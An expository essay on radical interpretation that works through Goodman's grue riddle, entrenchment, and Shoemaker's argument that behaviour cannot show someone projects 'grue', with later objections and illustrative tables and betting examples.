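# Radical interpretation and whether behaviour fixes what an agent's words mean

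## "Grue" and the task of interpreting a stranger

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what an agent believes, wants and means without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of its mind. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the task that name in 1973, echoing W. V. O. Quine's "radical translation". The interpreter has only behaviour to go on: what the agent says, what it does, and what it encounters at the time. Philosophers disagree about whether even a lifetime of behaviour is enough to fix what the agent's words mean.

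Two arguments approach the question from opposite sides. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that nothing an agent did could be good evidence that it generalises from experience in a certain bizarre way. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, presented a sceptic who holds that an agent's words and usage could stay the same while what it means by them differs. Both arguments use a kind of predicate (a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others) that Nelson Goodman devised for a puzzle about induction.

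### Goodman's riddle

To project a predicate is to infer that it applies to unexamined cases from the fact that it applies to examined ones. A chemist projects "conducts electricity" when she finds that every piece of copper so far conducts electricity and expects the same of the next piece. An agent's projective policy is its standing practice of projecting some predicates and not others.

Nobody projects every observed pattern onto new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* compares a piece of copper that conducts electricity with a man in a room who happens to be a third son. The copper supports the claim that all copper conducts electricity, but the man gives us no reason to think that the other men in the room are third sons. "All pieces of copper conduct electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" have the same grammatical form, so form cannot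 explain the difference. Philosophers call the copper generalisation lawlike, and Goodman showed how hard it is to say what makes a generalisation lawlike.

Fix a future time t, say the start of 2040. Then define two predicates:

- x is grue if and only if x is examined before t and green, or x is not examined before t and blue.
- x is bleen if and only if x is examined before t and blue, or x is not examined before t and green.

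Suppose that every emerald examined so far was green. Since they were all examined before t, they were also all grue. A gemmologist could replace "green" with "grue" throughout her notebook, and every entry would still be true. If the entries support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ only over emeralds that nobody examines before t.

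| Emerald | Predicates true of it if it is green | Predicates true of it if it is blue | "All emeralds are green" predicts | "All emeralds are grue" predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First examined before t | "green", "grue" | "blue", "bleen" | it is green | it is green |
| Not examined before t | "green", "bleen" | "blue", "grue" | it is green | it is blue |

All the evidence available before t is in the upper row, and the two hypotheses differ only in the lower one. If a miner digs up a new stone in 2041, it will be green according to one hypothesis and blue according to the other. Replacing 2040 with any other date yields another predicate of the same sort, so there are infinitely many grue-like predicates, each of which agrees with "green" on every case so far and differs from it on some later ones.

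A grue emerald need not change colour at t, though readers often take it to turn from green to blue then. A stone that somebody examined in 1990 and that stays green for ever is grue for ever. A stone that lies in the rock until 2041 is grue only if it is blue, in which case it may have been blue all along. Chow, who has collected Goodman's wordings from different editions of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, also reproduces a later correction in which Goodman insists that the definition "does not require that a thing change from green to blue" to remain grue. Some writers apply the word to momentary stages of things, and on that version a lasting emerald would have to change colour. Goodman thought that basically the same riddle arises either way.

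Someone who projects "grue" in Goodman's original sense expects emeralds mined from New Year's Day 2040 onwards to be blue, but doesn't expect the ones already in her jewellery box to change colour. An interpreter could therefore watch her handle familiar emeralds for decades, before and after that date, and see nothing odd.

It is tempting to complain that "grue" is a fake, because its definition mentions a time and "green" needs no such thing. Rudolf Carnap took roughly this line in 1947: the predicates fit for projection are purely qualitative ones, whose definitions name no particular time or place. Goodman's answer was to imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. To explain English to them, one would have to say:

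- x is green if and only if x is examined before t and grue, or x is not examined before t and bleen.
- x is blue if and only if x is examined before t and bleen, or x is not examined before t and grue.

As the table shows, green stones are grue in the upper row and bleen in the lower row, while no blue stone is grue in the upper row or bleen in the lower. These speakers therefore have to mention a date to define "green". Whether a definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts from, so it cannot distinguish the predicates that deserve projection.

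Philosophers dispute how much follows from this symmetry. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, points out that all parties accept the definitions, and that the definitions leave open a good deal about the world. A green emerald that someone has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, and so would not have been grue. A defender of "grue" can deny this and maintain that the stone would have been blue, but that is a claim about minerals, and it conflicts with much of what people know of physics, chemistry and optics. Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, argues that the riddle is new only if the symmetry is perfect, and that this dependence defeats its novelty because the symmetry holds only in contrived circumstances.

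Perhaps such replies give good reason to project "green". But they are less useful to an interpreter, who has to find out which predicate a stranger actually projects, and the stranger may be unreasonable.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution relies on the history of projection. A hypothesis is supported if it has positive instances, violated if it has negative ones, and exhausted if no instances remain to be checked. If two conflicting hypotheses are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A predicate is better entrenched if people have projected it earlier and more often, and it can also gain entrenchment from another predicate that they know to be true of the same things. People projected "green" long before anyone thought of "grue", so "all emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue".

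Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, notes that this solution has received little attention. One difficulty concerns predicates with little history of use. MacCartney (1990), in *On the Use of Pseudo-Empirical Induction in Mathematics*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, calls a number "gold" if adding 6 to it gives the sum of two odd primes. Goldbach's conjecture then becomes "all even numbers are gold", which researchers had verified up to one hundred million by 1980. This looks like a reasonable projection, and far more reasonable than a rival that makes an exception for one huge number nobody has checked. But "gold" has hardly any history outside the conjecture. It could inherit some from "even" only if mathematicians already knew that the two predicates cover the same numbers, which is the conjecture itself. MacCartney grants that Goodman never meant his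 theory for mathematics.

A more famous worry is that practice can change. If people projected "grue" for generations, until it was better entrenched than "green", Goodman's theory seems to imply that they would be right to expect blue emeralds after t. Shoemaker, whom MacCartney quotes, doubted that the theory could "afford relief to anyone who is troubled by skeptical doubts about induction". Goodman was not trying to offer such relief. He held that rules of inference and the particular inferences people accept are justified by their fit with each other, and by nothing else. He writes that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones".

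This is less extreme than it sounds, because the "right" predicates here are those that yield valid predictions, and a valid prediction can turn out false. How people talk does not affect what colour the emeralds of 2041 will be. The position is still uncomfortable, because a community that projected "grue" could be wrong about every new emerald from t onwards and yet, until those emeralds were examined, be faultless by the only standard Goodman recognises. Shoemaker tried to relieve this worry by arguing that nothing people did would be good evidence that they had really switched to "grue" rather than just changed their vocabulary.

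Goodman's theory also has a difficulty that turns the riddle into a problem about meaning. For Goodman, the class of things a word picks out becomes entrenched, and the word matters only as a label for that class. If English speakers had always used the sound "green" for the class of grue things, their history would favour "all emeralds are grue". Applying the theory therefore requires knowing which class a word has been picking out, and the record of past use fits both answers. It would be circular to choose between them by entrenchment, as MacCartney observes of his arithmetical version.

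### What the interpreter has to find out

Suppose we replace the community with a single stranger who speaks a language no one else knows. An interpreter follows her and records what she says, what she does and what is in front of her. She says "vell" when she picks up emeralds, limes and young leaves, and "tor" when she looks at sapphires or a clear sky. After some months he translates "vell" as "green" in his draft dictionary, but because it is not yet 2040, everything she has called "vell" was also grue.

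The interpreter might want to know what colour the stranger expects emeralds to be if nobody examines them before t, or he might want to know what she means by "vell". The answer to one question does not settle the other. Anyone who has followed Goodman's definition understands "grue" and still expects emeralds first examined after t to be green. A man who announces that all emeralds are grue may expect green ones too, if he means by "grue" what his neighbours mean by "green". He then disagrees with them only about a word. And the stranger might mean green by "vell" but expect blue emeralds after t because of some odd theory about mines.

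The interpreter also cannot simply ask the speaker. If she says that the next emerald will be vell, he cannot tell what she expects until he knows what "vell" means. Her actions may help. If she orders a setting to match a stone that is still in the ground, he can learn something about her expectation from the setting she chooses, although he needs to know what she counts as a match.

Warren's "grue" case shows how easily a disagreement about the world turns into a difference of meaning. He imagines a theorist who accepts all the ordinary facts that people have observed about a green emerald. The theorist adds only the judgement that a world in which that emerald is unobserved and blue is more like the actual world than one in which it is unobserved and green. Warren replies that someone who clear-headedly uses "similar" in this way no longer means similar by it, because drastic changes in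 use bring changes in meaning. The dispute is then merely verbal. This reply is plausible for a case this extreme, but an interpreter could give it whenever a stranger's talk sounds absurd. How soon he may do so depends on how far he must follow charity, the principle that an interpretation should make an agent largely right and reasonable by the interpreter's lights.

So far the interpreter has assumed that "vell" means something definite and that his job is to discover it. Asking whether it does requires distinguishing underdetermination from indeterminacy, which are easily confused. Evidence underdetermines the answer to a question when it fits several hypotheses, even though one of them may be true. The gemmologist's notebook underdetermines the colour of the next emerald, because the stone in the ground has a colour that she has not seen. A question is indeterminate when no fact makes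 one of the rival hypotheses true. If the meaning of "vell" is indeterminate between green and grue, even an observer who knew every fact could not say which it means.

Waiting for more evidence does not remove the underdetermination. Suppose that in 2040 the interpreter hands the stranger a newly mined green emerald and she says "vell" without hesitation. Her answer is strong evidence against the reading on which "vell" means grue with t at the start of 2040, but not against the readings with t in 2041, 2042 and so on. Any finite set of observations will leave infinitely many such readings. There may still be a fact about which reading is correct, just as a comet follows one path even though infinitely many curves fit any finite set of sightings of it.

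An inconclusive record shows that meaning is indeterminate only if nothing outside the record settles the question either. MacCartney accepts that nothing does. He argues that a rule the speaker has stated cannot settle it, since a sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule. For the other candidates, such as the speaker's dispositions (what she would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise), he relies on Kripke's arguments without going through them. He concludes that "the real facts concern merely what we have said", and that what people meant is a hypothesis like any other. But hypotheses about unmined emeralds are true or false, and if a hypothesis about meaning were like them, it would be true or false too. The case for indeterminacy therefore depends on whether Kripke succeeds in ruling out the candidates.

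Shoemaker argues that no possible behaviour would be good evidence of a policy of projecting "grue". He then goes further, saying that it seems no one can intelligibly contemplate adopting such a policy.

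## Shoemaker's argument against a partial switch to "grue"

Shoemaker, an American philosopher at Cornell, published his argument in 1975 as "On Projecting the Unprojectible". He imagines two men, Mr. A and Mr. B. Mr. A projects the same predicates as the rest of us, so he expects the next emerald to be green. Mr. B supposedly projects "grue". Shoemaker asks whether anything could give Mr. A good reason to believe this about Mr. B.

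Evidence of a partial switch to "grue" would have to support both the claim that Mr. B's policy is coherent, meaning that his projections don't contradict each other, and the claim that it differs from Mr. A's in more than words. Shoemaker argues that no evidence could support both. If Mr. B has simply renamed green, his policy is coherent but the same as Mr. A's. If he expects new emeralds to be blue and also expects them to look exactly like the old ones, his policy does differ from Mr. A's, but his expectations contradict each other.

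MacCartney, who reconstructs the argument to try it out on arithmetic, presents it as a search. He starts with the smallest change to the sensible Mr. A's policy that would count as projecting "grue", finds what is wrong with it, and repeats this with a larger change. Mr. B may project "grue" for some things only, or wherever Mr. A would project "green". If he does it everywhere, he may leave the rest of his vocabulary alone or change that too. Changing the whole vocabulary at once raises its own difficulties, and Shoemaker leaves it until last.

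### Projecting "grue" for emeralds only

Suppose Mr. B agrees with Mr. A about everything except that he projects "all emeralds are grue" and whatever plainly follows from it. He still projects "green" for leaves and limes. Since most of his policy is ordinary, he also accepts a generalisation that MacCartney quotes from Shoemaker: "Things visually indistinguishable from green things are themselves green." This generalisation would be hard to give up, because most people find out that things are green by looking.

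The other premises below, about emeralds, correspond to the ones MacCartney uses for numbers. An emerald is "Old" if Mr. B has it on his desk before t, and "New" if nobody examines it until after t.

1. Things visually indistinguishable from green things are themselves green. (Mr. B projects this.)
2. Emeralds with the same chemical make-up are visually indistinguishable in the same light. (He projects this too.)
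3. New has the same chemical make-up as Old. (He projects this from the emeralds that chemists have analysed.)
4. Old is green. (He has looked at it.)
5. New is visually indistinguishable from Old. (From 2 and 3.)
6. New is green. (From 1, 4 and 5.)
7. All emeralds are grue. (This projection sets him apart from Mr. A.)
8. New is grue. (From 7.)
9. New is blue. (From 8, since nobody examined New before t.)
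10. Nothing is green and blue all over, so 6 and 9 contradict each other.

Mr. B could try changing the rule about looks, so that things visually indistinguishable from grue things are grue. Old is grue as well as green, so New is grue too, as he wants. But the same rule covers leaves. A leaf that unfolds in 2041 and looks just like a pressed leaf from 2030 would have to be grue, and therefore blue, while Mr. B still expects new leaves to be green. He could restrict the rule to emeralds, but any other sign of colour, such as a spectrometer reading or a colour photograph, would support the same derivation. MacCartney says of his own version that the argument "can be made in a thousand ways".

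A subtler repair keeps the rule about green things but changes the notion of looking alike. Mr. B could define a grue-like counterpart of "visually indistinguishable". It agrees with the ordinary phrase for stones examined before t, but it holds between an old stone and a newly examined one when they look as different as green and blue. He then projects "emeralds with the same make-up are indistinguishable in the new sense", and expects New to look blue. But he also has evidence that stones with the same spectrometer reading look the same in the ordinary sense, and that emeralds with the same make-up give the same reading. If he projects both, he must expect New to look like Old, and the contradiction returns. He cannot avoid this by using the new phrase in every premise, because his test for green would then be whether a stone is indistinguishable in the new sense from a green thing. New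 would pass that test, and he would again have to call it green.

He could still deny that New has the same make-up as Old. MacCartney considers the arithmetical version of this escape, which he says does not arise in Shoemaker's argument. He adds that in a close parallel to that argument, the escape would count as unreasonable rather than inconsistent. That seems right, and it limits what the derivation proves. A man who thinks that the emeralds still in the ground have a different composition may be badly wrong, but he doesn't contradict himself. On the other hand, Mr. A can describe this man's opinion without using "grue". The man thinks that past emeralds are a poor guide to the rest, so he isn't extending a pattern from past emeralds to future ones.

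### Saying "grue" wherever Mr. A says "green"

The limited policy failed because Mr. B's ordinary projections about green things conflicted with his odd one about emeralds. He could instead project "grue" wherever Mr. A projects "green", and "bleen" wherever Mr. A projects "blue", while keeping the rest of his vocabulary, including "visually indistinguishable" and "alike in colour". He would then hold without exception that things visually indistinguishable from grue things are grue. The new leaf would create no conflict, because he would expect new leaves to be grue as well.

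Until t the two men use their colour words in the same way, and both call Old "green" and "grue". Then a miner digs up New, which looks just like Old. Mr. A calls New green and says that he was right. Mr. B calls it grue and says that he was right too, because every grue emerald he had seen looked like New and he expected New to look that way.

In MacCartney's version of the story, one of two mathematicians insists that a single enormous number is an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. An angel brings two boxes that test numbers against the conjecture reliably but not conclusively, and both indicate that the enormous number satisfies it. The second mathematician gloats. The first calmly replies that the results confirm his own predictions, and that it has always amused him that his rival expected a test to vindicate only one of them.

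Mr. B applies "grue" to exactly the things that Mr. A calls "green", and on the same grounds. After t, nobody can tell by looking whether a green stone is grue, so someone who meant grue would have to ask about the stone's history. Mr. B applies the word without asking. By far the simplest explanation available to Mr. A is that "grue" is Mr. B's word for green.

Mr. B won't help his case by reciting Goodman's definition, because Mr. A can reinterpret the other colour words in it too.

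| Stone | Mr. A's words for it | Mr. B's words for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green, examined before t | "green", "grue" | "green", "grue" |
| Green, not examined before t | "green", "bleen" | "blue", "grue" |

Mr. B calls New "blue" because he infers this from his definition, given that New is grue and nobody examined it before t. Mr. A can take Mr. B's "grue" to mean green, his "green" to mean grue and his "blue" to mean bleen. On this reading, everything in the right-hand column is true, and so is the definition. The translated definition is the one Goodman's imaginary speakers of "grue" and "bleen" would have needed to define "green".

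Mr. B fails a condition that MacCartney calls the same-ascriptions requirement. Mr. A may suppose Mr. B means grue by "grue" only if they apply "green" and "grue" to the same things. New is not grue in Mr. A's sense, yet Mr. B calls it grue. So Mr. A has no reason to think Mr. B has been projecting grue, and their disagreement about emeralds is only about a word.

Taken strictly, the requirement is too strong. Two botanists can mean the same thing by "poisonous" and disagree about a mushroom, and anyone can misapply a word they understand when the light is bad. But Mr. B applies "grue" to every green thing first examined after t, in good light and after reflection, and never takes it back, so this isn't a slip. An interpreter who takes him to mean grue has to explain why he is wrong every time, while one who takes him to mean green has no error to explain.

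In *Phenomenal Similarity*, an article from the same year, Shoemaker gives a further reason for taking Mr. B to mean green. He considers how a person could name a feature of his own experience by attending to it. The name can attach to the feature only if a lawlike connection links the feature's presence to the person's readiness to apply the name. Otherwise, he would apply it correctly only by accident. Shoemaker concludes that, at least when people learn a word from samples, the word can apparently come to stand only for something projectible. Predicates like "grue" have to be introduced by definition or by a list of the things they apply to. If this is right, and Mr. B learned "grue" from samples, he learned a word for green. If he learned it from Goodman's definition, his grasp of it depends on what he means by "green" and "blue", which is just as much in doubt.

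Another case in the same article suggests how Mr. A should choose between translations. Shoemaker imagines that the way colours look to people is inverted one minute, so that blue things look as yellow ones did, and inverted back the next. Nobody notices, because their memories are systematically falsified. One can define a sense of "looks the same" in which a blue door never looks the same for two minutes running, and another in which it always does. Shoemaker holds that people actually use the sense that explains how they recognise things and tell them apart. Insisting on the other would be perverse, he thinks, in the same way as taking an ordinary person to mean grue by "green". By the same standard, Mr. A should give Mr. B's "grue" the meaning that explains how Mr. B sorts emeralds, and Mr. B sorts them by whether they are green.

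### "Alike in colour" and "alike in schmolor"

Suppose Mr. A ignores all this and takes Mr. B's words at face value. Mr. B's policy is then inconsistent. He kept the phrase "alike in colour", so he projects "all emeralds are alike in colour", as Mr. A does. He should therefore expect New and Old to be alike in colour. But Old is green, and New is blue if it is grue and nobody examined it before t, so Mr. B has to predict that a green stone and a blue stone will be alike in colour.

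The obvious remedy is to replace "alike in colour" as well. Two things are alike in schmolor, Shoemaker's term, if they share a property that is grue-like relative to a colour, such as grue or bleen. An old green emerald and a blue one first examined after t are alike in schmolor, since both are grue. So are an old sapphire and a green emerald first examined after t, since both are bleen. If Mr. B projects "all emeralds are alike in schmolor", he can expect New to be blue and alike in schmolor to Old without contradicting himself.

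This may also seem to make the two men use their words the same way again. New turns out to be green, so it matches an old sapphire in schmolor. Mr. B will presumably call it bleen, agree that it is green and admit that his prediction failed. He would then be applying every colour word as Mr. A does, and Mr. A would have some reason to think that Mr. B had been projecting grue all along.

Shoemaker replies that we have no reason to expect Mr. B to find New alike in schmolor to the sapphire. Mr. A judges whether two stones are alike in colour by relying on the generalisation that things that look the same are alike in colour. Mr. B projects "schmolor" where Mr. A projects "colour", so he relies on the generalisation that things that look the same are alike in schmolor. New looks the same as Old and quite different from the sapphire, so Mr. B judges that New is alike in schmolor to Old and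 calls it grue. Mr. A should conclude that "schmolor" is Mr. B's word for colour.

The difficulty recurs if Mr. B replaces "look the same" with a new phrase. He still needs some way to tell when the new phrase applies, perhaps a spectrometer reading. New gives the same reading as Old, so he applies the phrase to the pair, and the same conclusions about "schmolor" and "grue" follow.

MacCartney was puzzled about why Shoemaker spends so much of his paper arguing that Mr. B's policy is the same as ours if he thinks the policy is incoherent before the introduction of "schmolor". Read strictly, the two claims imply that our policy is incoherent too, but MacCartney is sure Shoemaker did not intend this. MacCartney keeps both arguments in his reconstruction because the argument for sameness introduces concepts that he needs later.

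A better reason to keep both arguments is that they concern different readings of Mr. B's words. The contradiction depends on the principle that no green thing is alike in colour to a blue one. That principle holds if Mr. B uses "green" and "blue" to mean green and blue. If he uses them to mean grue and bleen, there is no contradiction, since Old is grue, New is bleen, and both are the colour of grass. Mr. B is incoherent on the first reading and ordinary on the second, so neither gives him a coherent policy that rivals ours. Shoemaker needs the argument for sameness because Mr. A could otherwise say that Mr. B does project grue and is simply muddled, as people often are.

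### Evidential generalisations

Shoemaker traces these failures to the way people find out what properties things have. A gemmologist can't record that an emerald is green without relying on generalisations she already accepts: that things that look like this in daylight are green, and that her lamp doesn't tint what it shines on. Shoemaker calls these evidential generalisations. In a passage that MacCartney quotes, he writes that the generalisations we accept "determine what we count as evidence concerning what properties things have". The usual telling of Goodman's riddle omits this reliance, because it starts with the observations and raises the question of which predicate to project only afterwards.

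A change in what Mr. B projects therefore affects his descriptions as well as his predictions. Once he projects "things that look like this are grue", he also uses that generalisation to describe the stone in his hand. The resulting description is Mr. A's best evidence that Mr. B means green, even though the projection was supposed to make their policies differ.

Shoemaker grants that people can see directly that two emeralds are alike in colour, without relying on a generalisation, but he denies that this makes such likenesses independent of induction. In an example he borrows from Quine, an animal that has been rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. No animal could form habits without some inborn sense of likeness, and Quine refers to Darwin to explain why this sense picks out the likenesses that make for successful predictions.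 On Shoemaker's account, likenesses among things in nature involve shared projectible properties, and we can see them at once because evolution has made our experiences alike when the things are alike. So even though Mr. A easily sees that two emeralds match, their matching in colour may still be connected with what he projects.

### Betting on a paint chip

Since Mr. B's words are open to reinterpretation, Mr. A might offer him a bet instead. Behaviour other than speech can be evidence about colour. Shoemaker describes a man who keeps paper clips in a blue box and stamps in a yellow box of the same shape. If he reaches for the blue box while holding a newly addressed envelope, that is some evidence that blue things now look to him the way yellow things used to.

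In 2039 Mr. A produces a paint chip that matches Old and that both men call green. In 2041 a passer-by who knows nothing of the dispute will hold New against the chip in daylight and decide whether they match. Mr. B may bet either way.

If he bets for a match, he seems to expect what Mr. A expects. His announcement that New will be grue is then no sign that he expects a blue stone, and Mr. A should translate "grue" as "green". If he bets against a match, he seems to expect New to look different from every emerald he has handled. This would be a real disagreement, and it looks like exactly the evidence Shoemaker thinks impossible.

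But what either choice shows depends on what Mr. B means by "match". Practice bets will not settle that, since they all take place before t. If he takes "match" to mean alike in schmolor, expecting a blue stone is a reason to bet for a match, because a blue New and the green chip would both be grue. Expecting a green stone is then a reason to bet against. Mr. A can sort this out only after t, by watching whether Mr. B thinks he has won. Suppose New turns out to be green:

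| Mr. B's bet | His verdict on seeing New | What he meant by "match" | What he had expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For a match | They match, and he has won | Alike in colour | A green stone |
| For a match | They don't match, and he has lost | Alike in schmolor | A blue stone |
| Against a match | They match, and he has lost | Alike in colour | A blue stone |
| Against a match | They don't match, and he has won | Alike in schmolor | A green stone |

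If Mr. B thinks he has won the bet, he expected what Mr. A expected, whichever side he took. If he thinks he has lost, he probably expected a blue emerald, but we can't tell from the bet why. Projecting "grue" means expecting a blue emerald because the examined ones were all grue, and Mr. B may have had a different reason, such as a fortune-teller's prediction.

Mr. A can investigate further with side bets. Suppose Mr. B uses "match" as everyone else does, and is so sure of each of these claims that he will stake £9 to win £1 on it:

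- New has the same chemical make-up as Old.
- New either differs from Old in make-up or looks just like it.
- New does not look just like Old.

At most two of the three can be true, so at best he wins £2 and loses £9, which leaves him at least £7 poorer whatever the miner digs up. He is sure to lose because projecting "grue" for emeralds only is contradictory. He can avoid the loss by declining to bet that New has the same make-up as Old, but then he is back to the odd theory about minerals, which Mr. A can describe without using "grue".

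He might also decline to bet that emeralds of the same make-up look alike, because he expects every sign of colour, including spectrometer readings, to change together for everything first examined after t. When New arrives and is plainly green, he pays up, says that it isn't grue and agrees with Mr. A about its colour. Nothing so far shows that this man is incoherent, or that he means green by "grue". He is the most serious candidate for someone who really projects "grue", but he has changed much more than his colour words, and Shoemaker needs a different argument against him.

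## Shoemaker's argument against a complete switch, and the objections to it

The man who expects every sign of colour to change together has altered most of what he projects about colour. In a complete switch, Mr. B also alters everything else he projects, so that each predicate he projects is grue-like relative to one of Mr. A's. This is the hardest case for Shoemaker because the two men may now apply all their words to the same things.

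Mr. B relies on different evidential generalisations from Mr. A, and these affect how he describes what he sees. Shoemaker doesn't think it follows that the two would describe stones first examined after t differently, because two people can disagree about whether a generalisation is projectible and still both accept it. His example is "all emerires are grue", where an emerire is an emerald examined before t or a sapphire not examined before t. Mr. A accepts this generalisation because he thinks that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue. He doesn't accept it because of the emerires examined so far, which were all emeralds and so gave him no evidence about the colour of sapphires.

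### Emeralds, rubies and emerubies

Shoemaker's main example concerns how people recognise gems. Something is emerald-like if it has the cluster of properties that Mr. A takes as showing that a stone is an emerald, and "ruby-like" works in the same way. Mr. A projects two generalisations, that emerald-like stones are emeralds and that ruby-like stones are rubies. Either could turn out to be false, since a good fake might have all the right properties. Mr. B projects different predicates:

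- x is an emeruby if and only if x is examined before t and an emerald, or x is not examined before t and a ruby.
- x is emeruby-like if and only if x is examined before t and emerald-like, or x is not examined before t and ruby-like.

He also needs words for the opposite combination. A stone is a rumerald if it is a ruby examined before t or an emerald not examined before t, and "rumerald-like" has a matching definition. Mr. B projects "if something is emeruby-like, it is an emeruby" and "if something is rumerald-like, it is a rumerald".

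Suppose both men know when each of these crystals came out of the ground:

| Newly mined stone | How Mr. A classifies it | How Mr. B classifies it | What both end up calling it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green crystal, 2039 | Emerald-like, so an emerald | Emeruby-like, so an emeruby | "emerald", "emeruby" |
| Red crystal, 2039 | Ruby-like, so a ruby | Rumerald-like, so a rumerald | "ruby", "rumerald" |
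| Green crystal, 2041 | Emerald-like, so an emerald | Rumerald-like, so a rumerald | "emerald", "rumerald" |
| Red crystal, 2041 | Ruby-like, so a ruby | Emeruby-like, so an emeruby | "ruby", "emeruby" |

Each man uses the definitions to convert his own classification into the other's, and they agree about every stone. Mr. A can't dismiss "emeruby" the way he dismissed "grue", by treating it as Mr. B's word for emeralds, because Mr. B stops applying it to newly mined green crystals at t and starts applying it to red ones. The same-ascriptions requirement is satisfied.

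Mr. A's pair of generalisations is logically equivalent to Mr. B's. Each pair implies that green crystals are emeralds and red ones are rubies, in both 2039 and 2041. The men differ only about which past cases support which future ones. Mr. A expects the red crystal of 2041 to be a ruby because earlier ruby-like stones were rubies, while Mr. B expects the same because earlier emerald-like stones were emeralds.

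### The charge of irrelevance

Shoemaker's argument, in a passage that MacCartney quotes, depends on this difference. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If Mr. B means emeruby by "emeruby", he calls the red crystal of 2041 an emeruby because it is emeruby-like and because emeruby-like stones before t were emerubies.
2. Given the definitions, he is inferring that ruby-like stones are rubies after t from the fact that emerald-like stones were emeralds before t.
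3. From Mr. A's point of view, that fact is irrelevant to the conclusion.
4. We should not expect someone who applies a word on irrelevant grounds to apply it to the right things. If he does, it is a coincidence.
5. So the hypothesis that Mr. B means emeruby does not explain why he calls the crystal an emeruby, and his calling it one is no evidence for the hypothesis.

The principle behind step 4 is sensible. Suppose a trainee doctor calls a rash "measles" whenever the patient was born in March, and by luck every such patient has measles. His correct diagnoses give us little reason to think he means measles by the word.

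Step 3 is less secure. In *On projecting grue* (1976), John Moreland argues that no one can rule predicates like "grue" unprojectible in advance. He thinks that whether to project one depends on the ways in which the sample is random. For example, a warehouse might send out its green balls for inspection first and hold back the blue ones until 2040. Someone who knew this would expect every uninspected ball to be blue and would be right to project "grue" for the balls. She isn't a Mr. B, because she is relying on knowledge about the warehouse that she can state in ordinary colour words. But her case shows that relevance depends on background knowledge, and Mr. B also has a lot of background knowledge.

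In particular, he has seen that every stone so far belonged to the kind it looked like. This generalisation is the same in both vocabularies, since it still applies to exactly the same stones if we replace emeralds and rubies with emerubies and rumeralds and change the matching looks in the same way. Mr. B can therefore accept it without giving up his switch, and it gives him a reason, which Mr. A must recognise as good, to think that the red crystal is a ruby. Mr. B's words could hardly match Mr. A's without this generalisation, because if his word for the look didn't change along with his word for the kind, he would call the wrong stones emerubies after t.

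Step 4 is also doubtful when applied to Mr. B. The trainee would misdiagnose the next patient born in March who had a different rash, but Mr. B would classify the next hundred crystals correctly, and if the red one had been green he would have called it a rumerald. Sailors once steered accurately by an astronomy that put the earth at the centre of the universe, and their accuracy was not a coincidence. Mr. B's use of the word may likewise track emerubies reliably even if his reasoning is bad by Mr. A's standards.

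Mr. A also has no better translation. "Emerald" fits what Mr. B says about new stones only before t, and "ruby" fits only afterwards. A translation that changes from one to the other at t is the definition of "emeruby". Mr. A could suppose instead that Mr. B's words all changed meaning at t, but he would then have to explain why Mr. B announced the change years in advance.

### Two tests for Mr. B

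If the men differ over which past cases support which future ones, they should behave differently whenever the record is mixed. Suppose that before t every emerald-like stone was an emerald, but one in ten ruby-like stones was red glass. After t, Mr. A buys green crystals without hesitation and pays a laboratory to test the red ones. In Mr. B's terms, every emeruby-like stone was genuine, but one in ten rumerald-like stones was a fake. He therefore trusts the new red crystals and sends the new green ones to the laboratory.

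Mr. A can observe this without translating a word. He could explain a single case by attributing to Mr. B the odd belief that forgers switched from rubies to emeralds at t. But if the same crossover appeared in how Mr. B treated metals and mushrooms, Mr. A would have to attribute another odd belief to him for each. The hypothesis that Mr. B groups his evidence by grue-like predicates would explain all the cases. This seems to be good evidence that Mr. B has an unusual projective policy.

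Another test is more favourable to Shoemaker. In 2041 Mr. A shuffles a tray of rubies, half mined in 2039 and half in 2041, and asks Mr. B to pick out the emerubies. The older stones are rumeralds and the newer ones are emerubies, but they all look alike. If Mr. B picks by eye, he will get many wrong and no longer satisfy the same-ascriptions requirement. If he asks for the mine's records, he is using "emeruby" as someone who understood Mr. A's definition would, but he is also starting from a look that old and new rubies share and then working out which word applies.

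This suggests that his switch isn't complete, because he still relies on ordinary likenesses to find out which of his own predicates apply. He may still project "emeruby", just as doctors project "has a body mass index over 30", which they work out from a patient's height and weight. To do without ordinary likenesses, he would have to see at a glance whether anyone had examined a stone before t. He would then differ from us in his senses as well as in his policy, because old and new rubies would not look alike to him.

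Shoemaker may therefore be right that no creature with human senses could switch every predicate at once. That is a weaker claim than the one he makes, since a Mr. B who switches most of them could still be recognisable.

### Whether Mr. B can return the charge

Mr. B could accuse Mr. A of irrelevance in the same way. Mr. A concludes that the red crystal of 2041 is a ruby because earlier ruby-like stones were rubies. In Mr. B's vocabulary, Mr. A is concluding that emeruby-like stones are emerubies after t because rumerald-like stones were rumeralds before t.

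Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that language dependence (verdicts about evidence that vary with the choice of basic predicates) is a problem for any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because evidence alone does not contain enough information to favor some conclusions over others in any substantive way. If he is right, the problem affects Shoemaker's informal judgement of relevance as well as formal theories of induction.

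Shoemaker says he is judging from Mr. A's point of view. This is enough for part of his purpose, because Mr. A has to weigh the evidence about Mr. B by some standard and has only his own. But if Mr. B accepted the same argument, he would wrongly conclude that nothing could show him that Mr. A projects "ruby". The argument can show at most that neither man could recognise the other's policy, not that only one of the policies exists.

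Warren considers when appealing to this kind of symmetry shows that the other side is begging the question. Some defenders of "grue" might hold that an emerald's colour depends on whether anyone observes it. We can then appeal to our general theory of nature, which rests on a long history of observation and explanation. We don't have to set that theory aside just because someone has invented a new predicate.

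The defenders might instead differ from us only in what they count as similar. In Warren's example, they project "grue" with t at the start of 2020 and deduce that an emerald first seen after that date is blue, but when they look at it, they see that it is green. Pointing this out doesn't beg the question, because they agree with us about the colours of particular stones. If they move the date to 2021, their prediction will fail again a year later.

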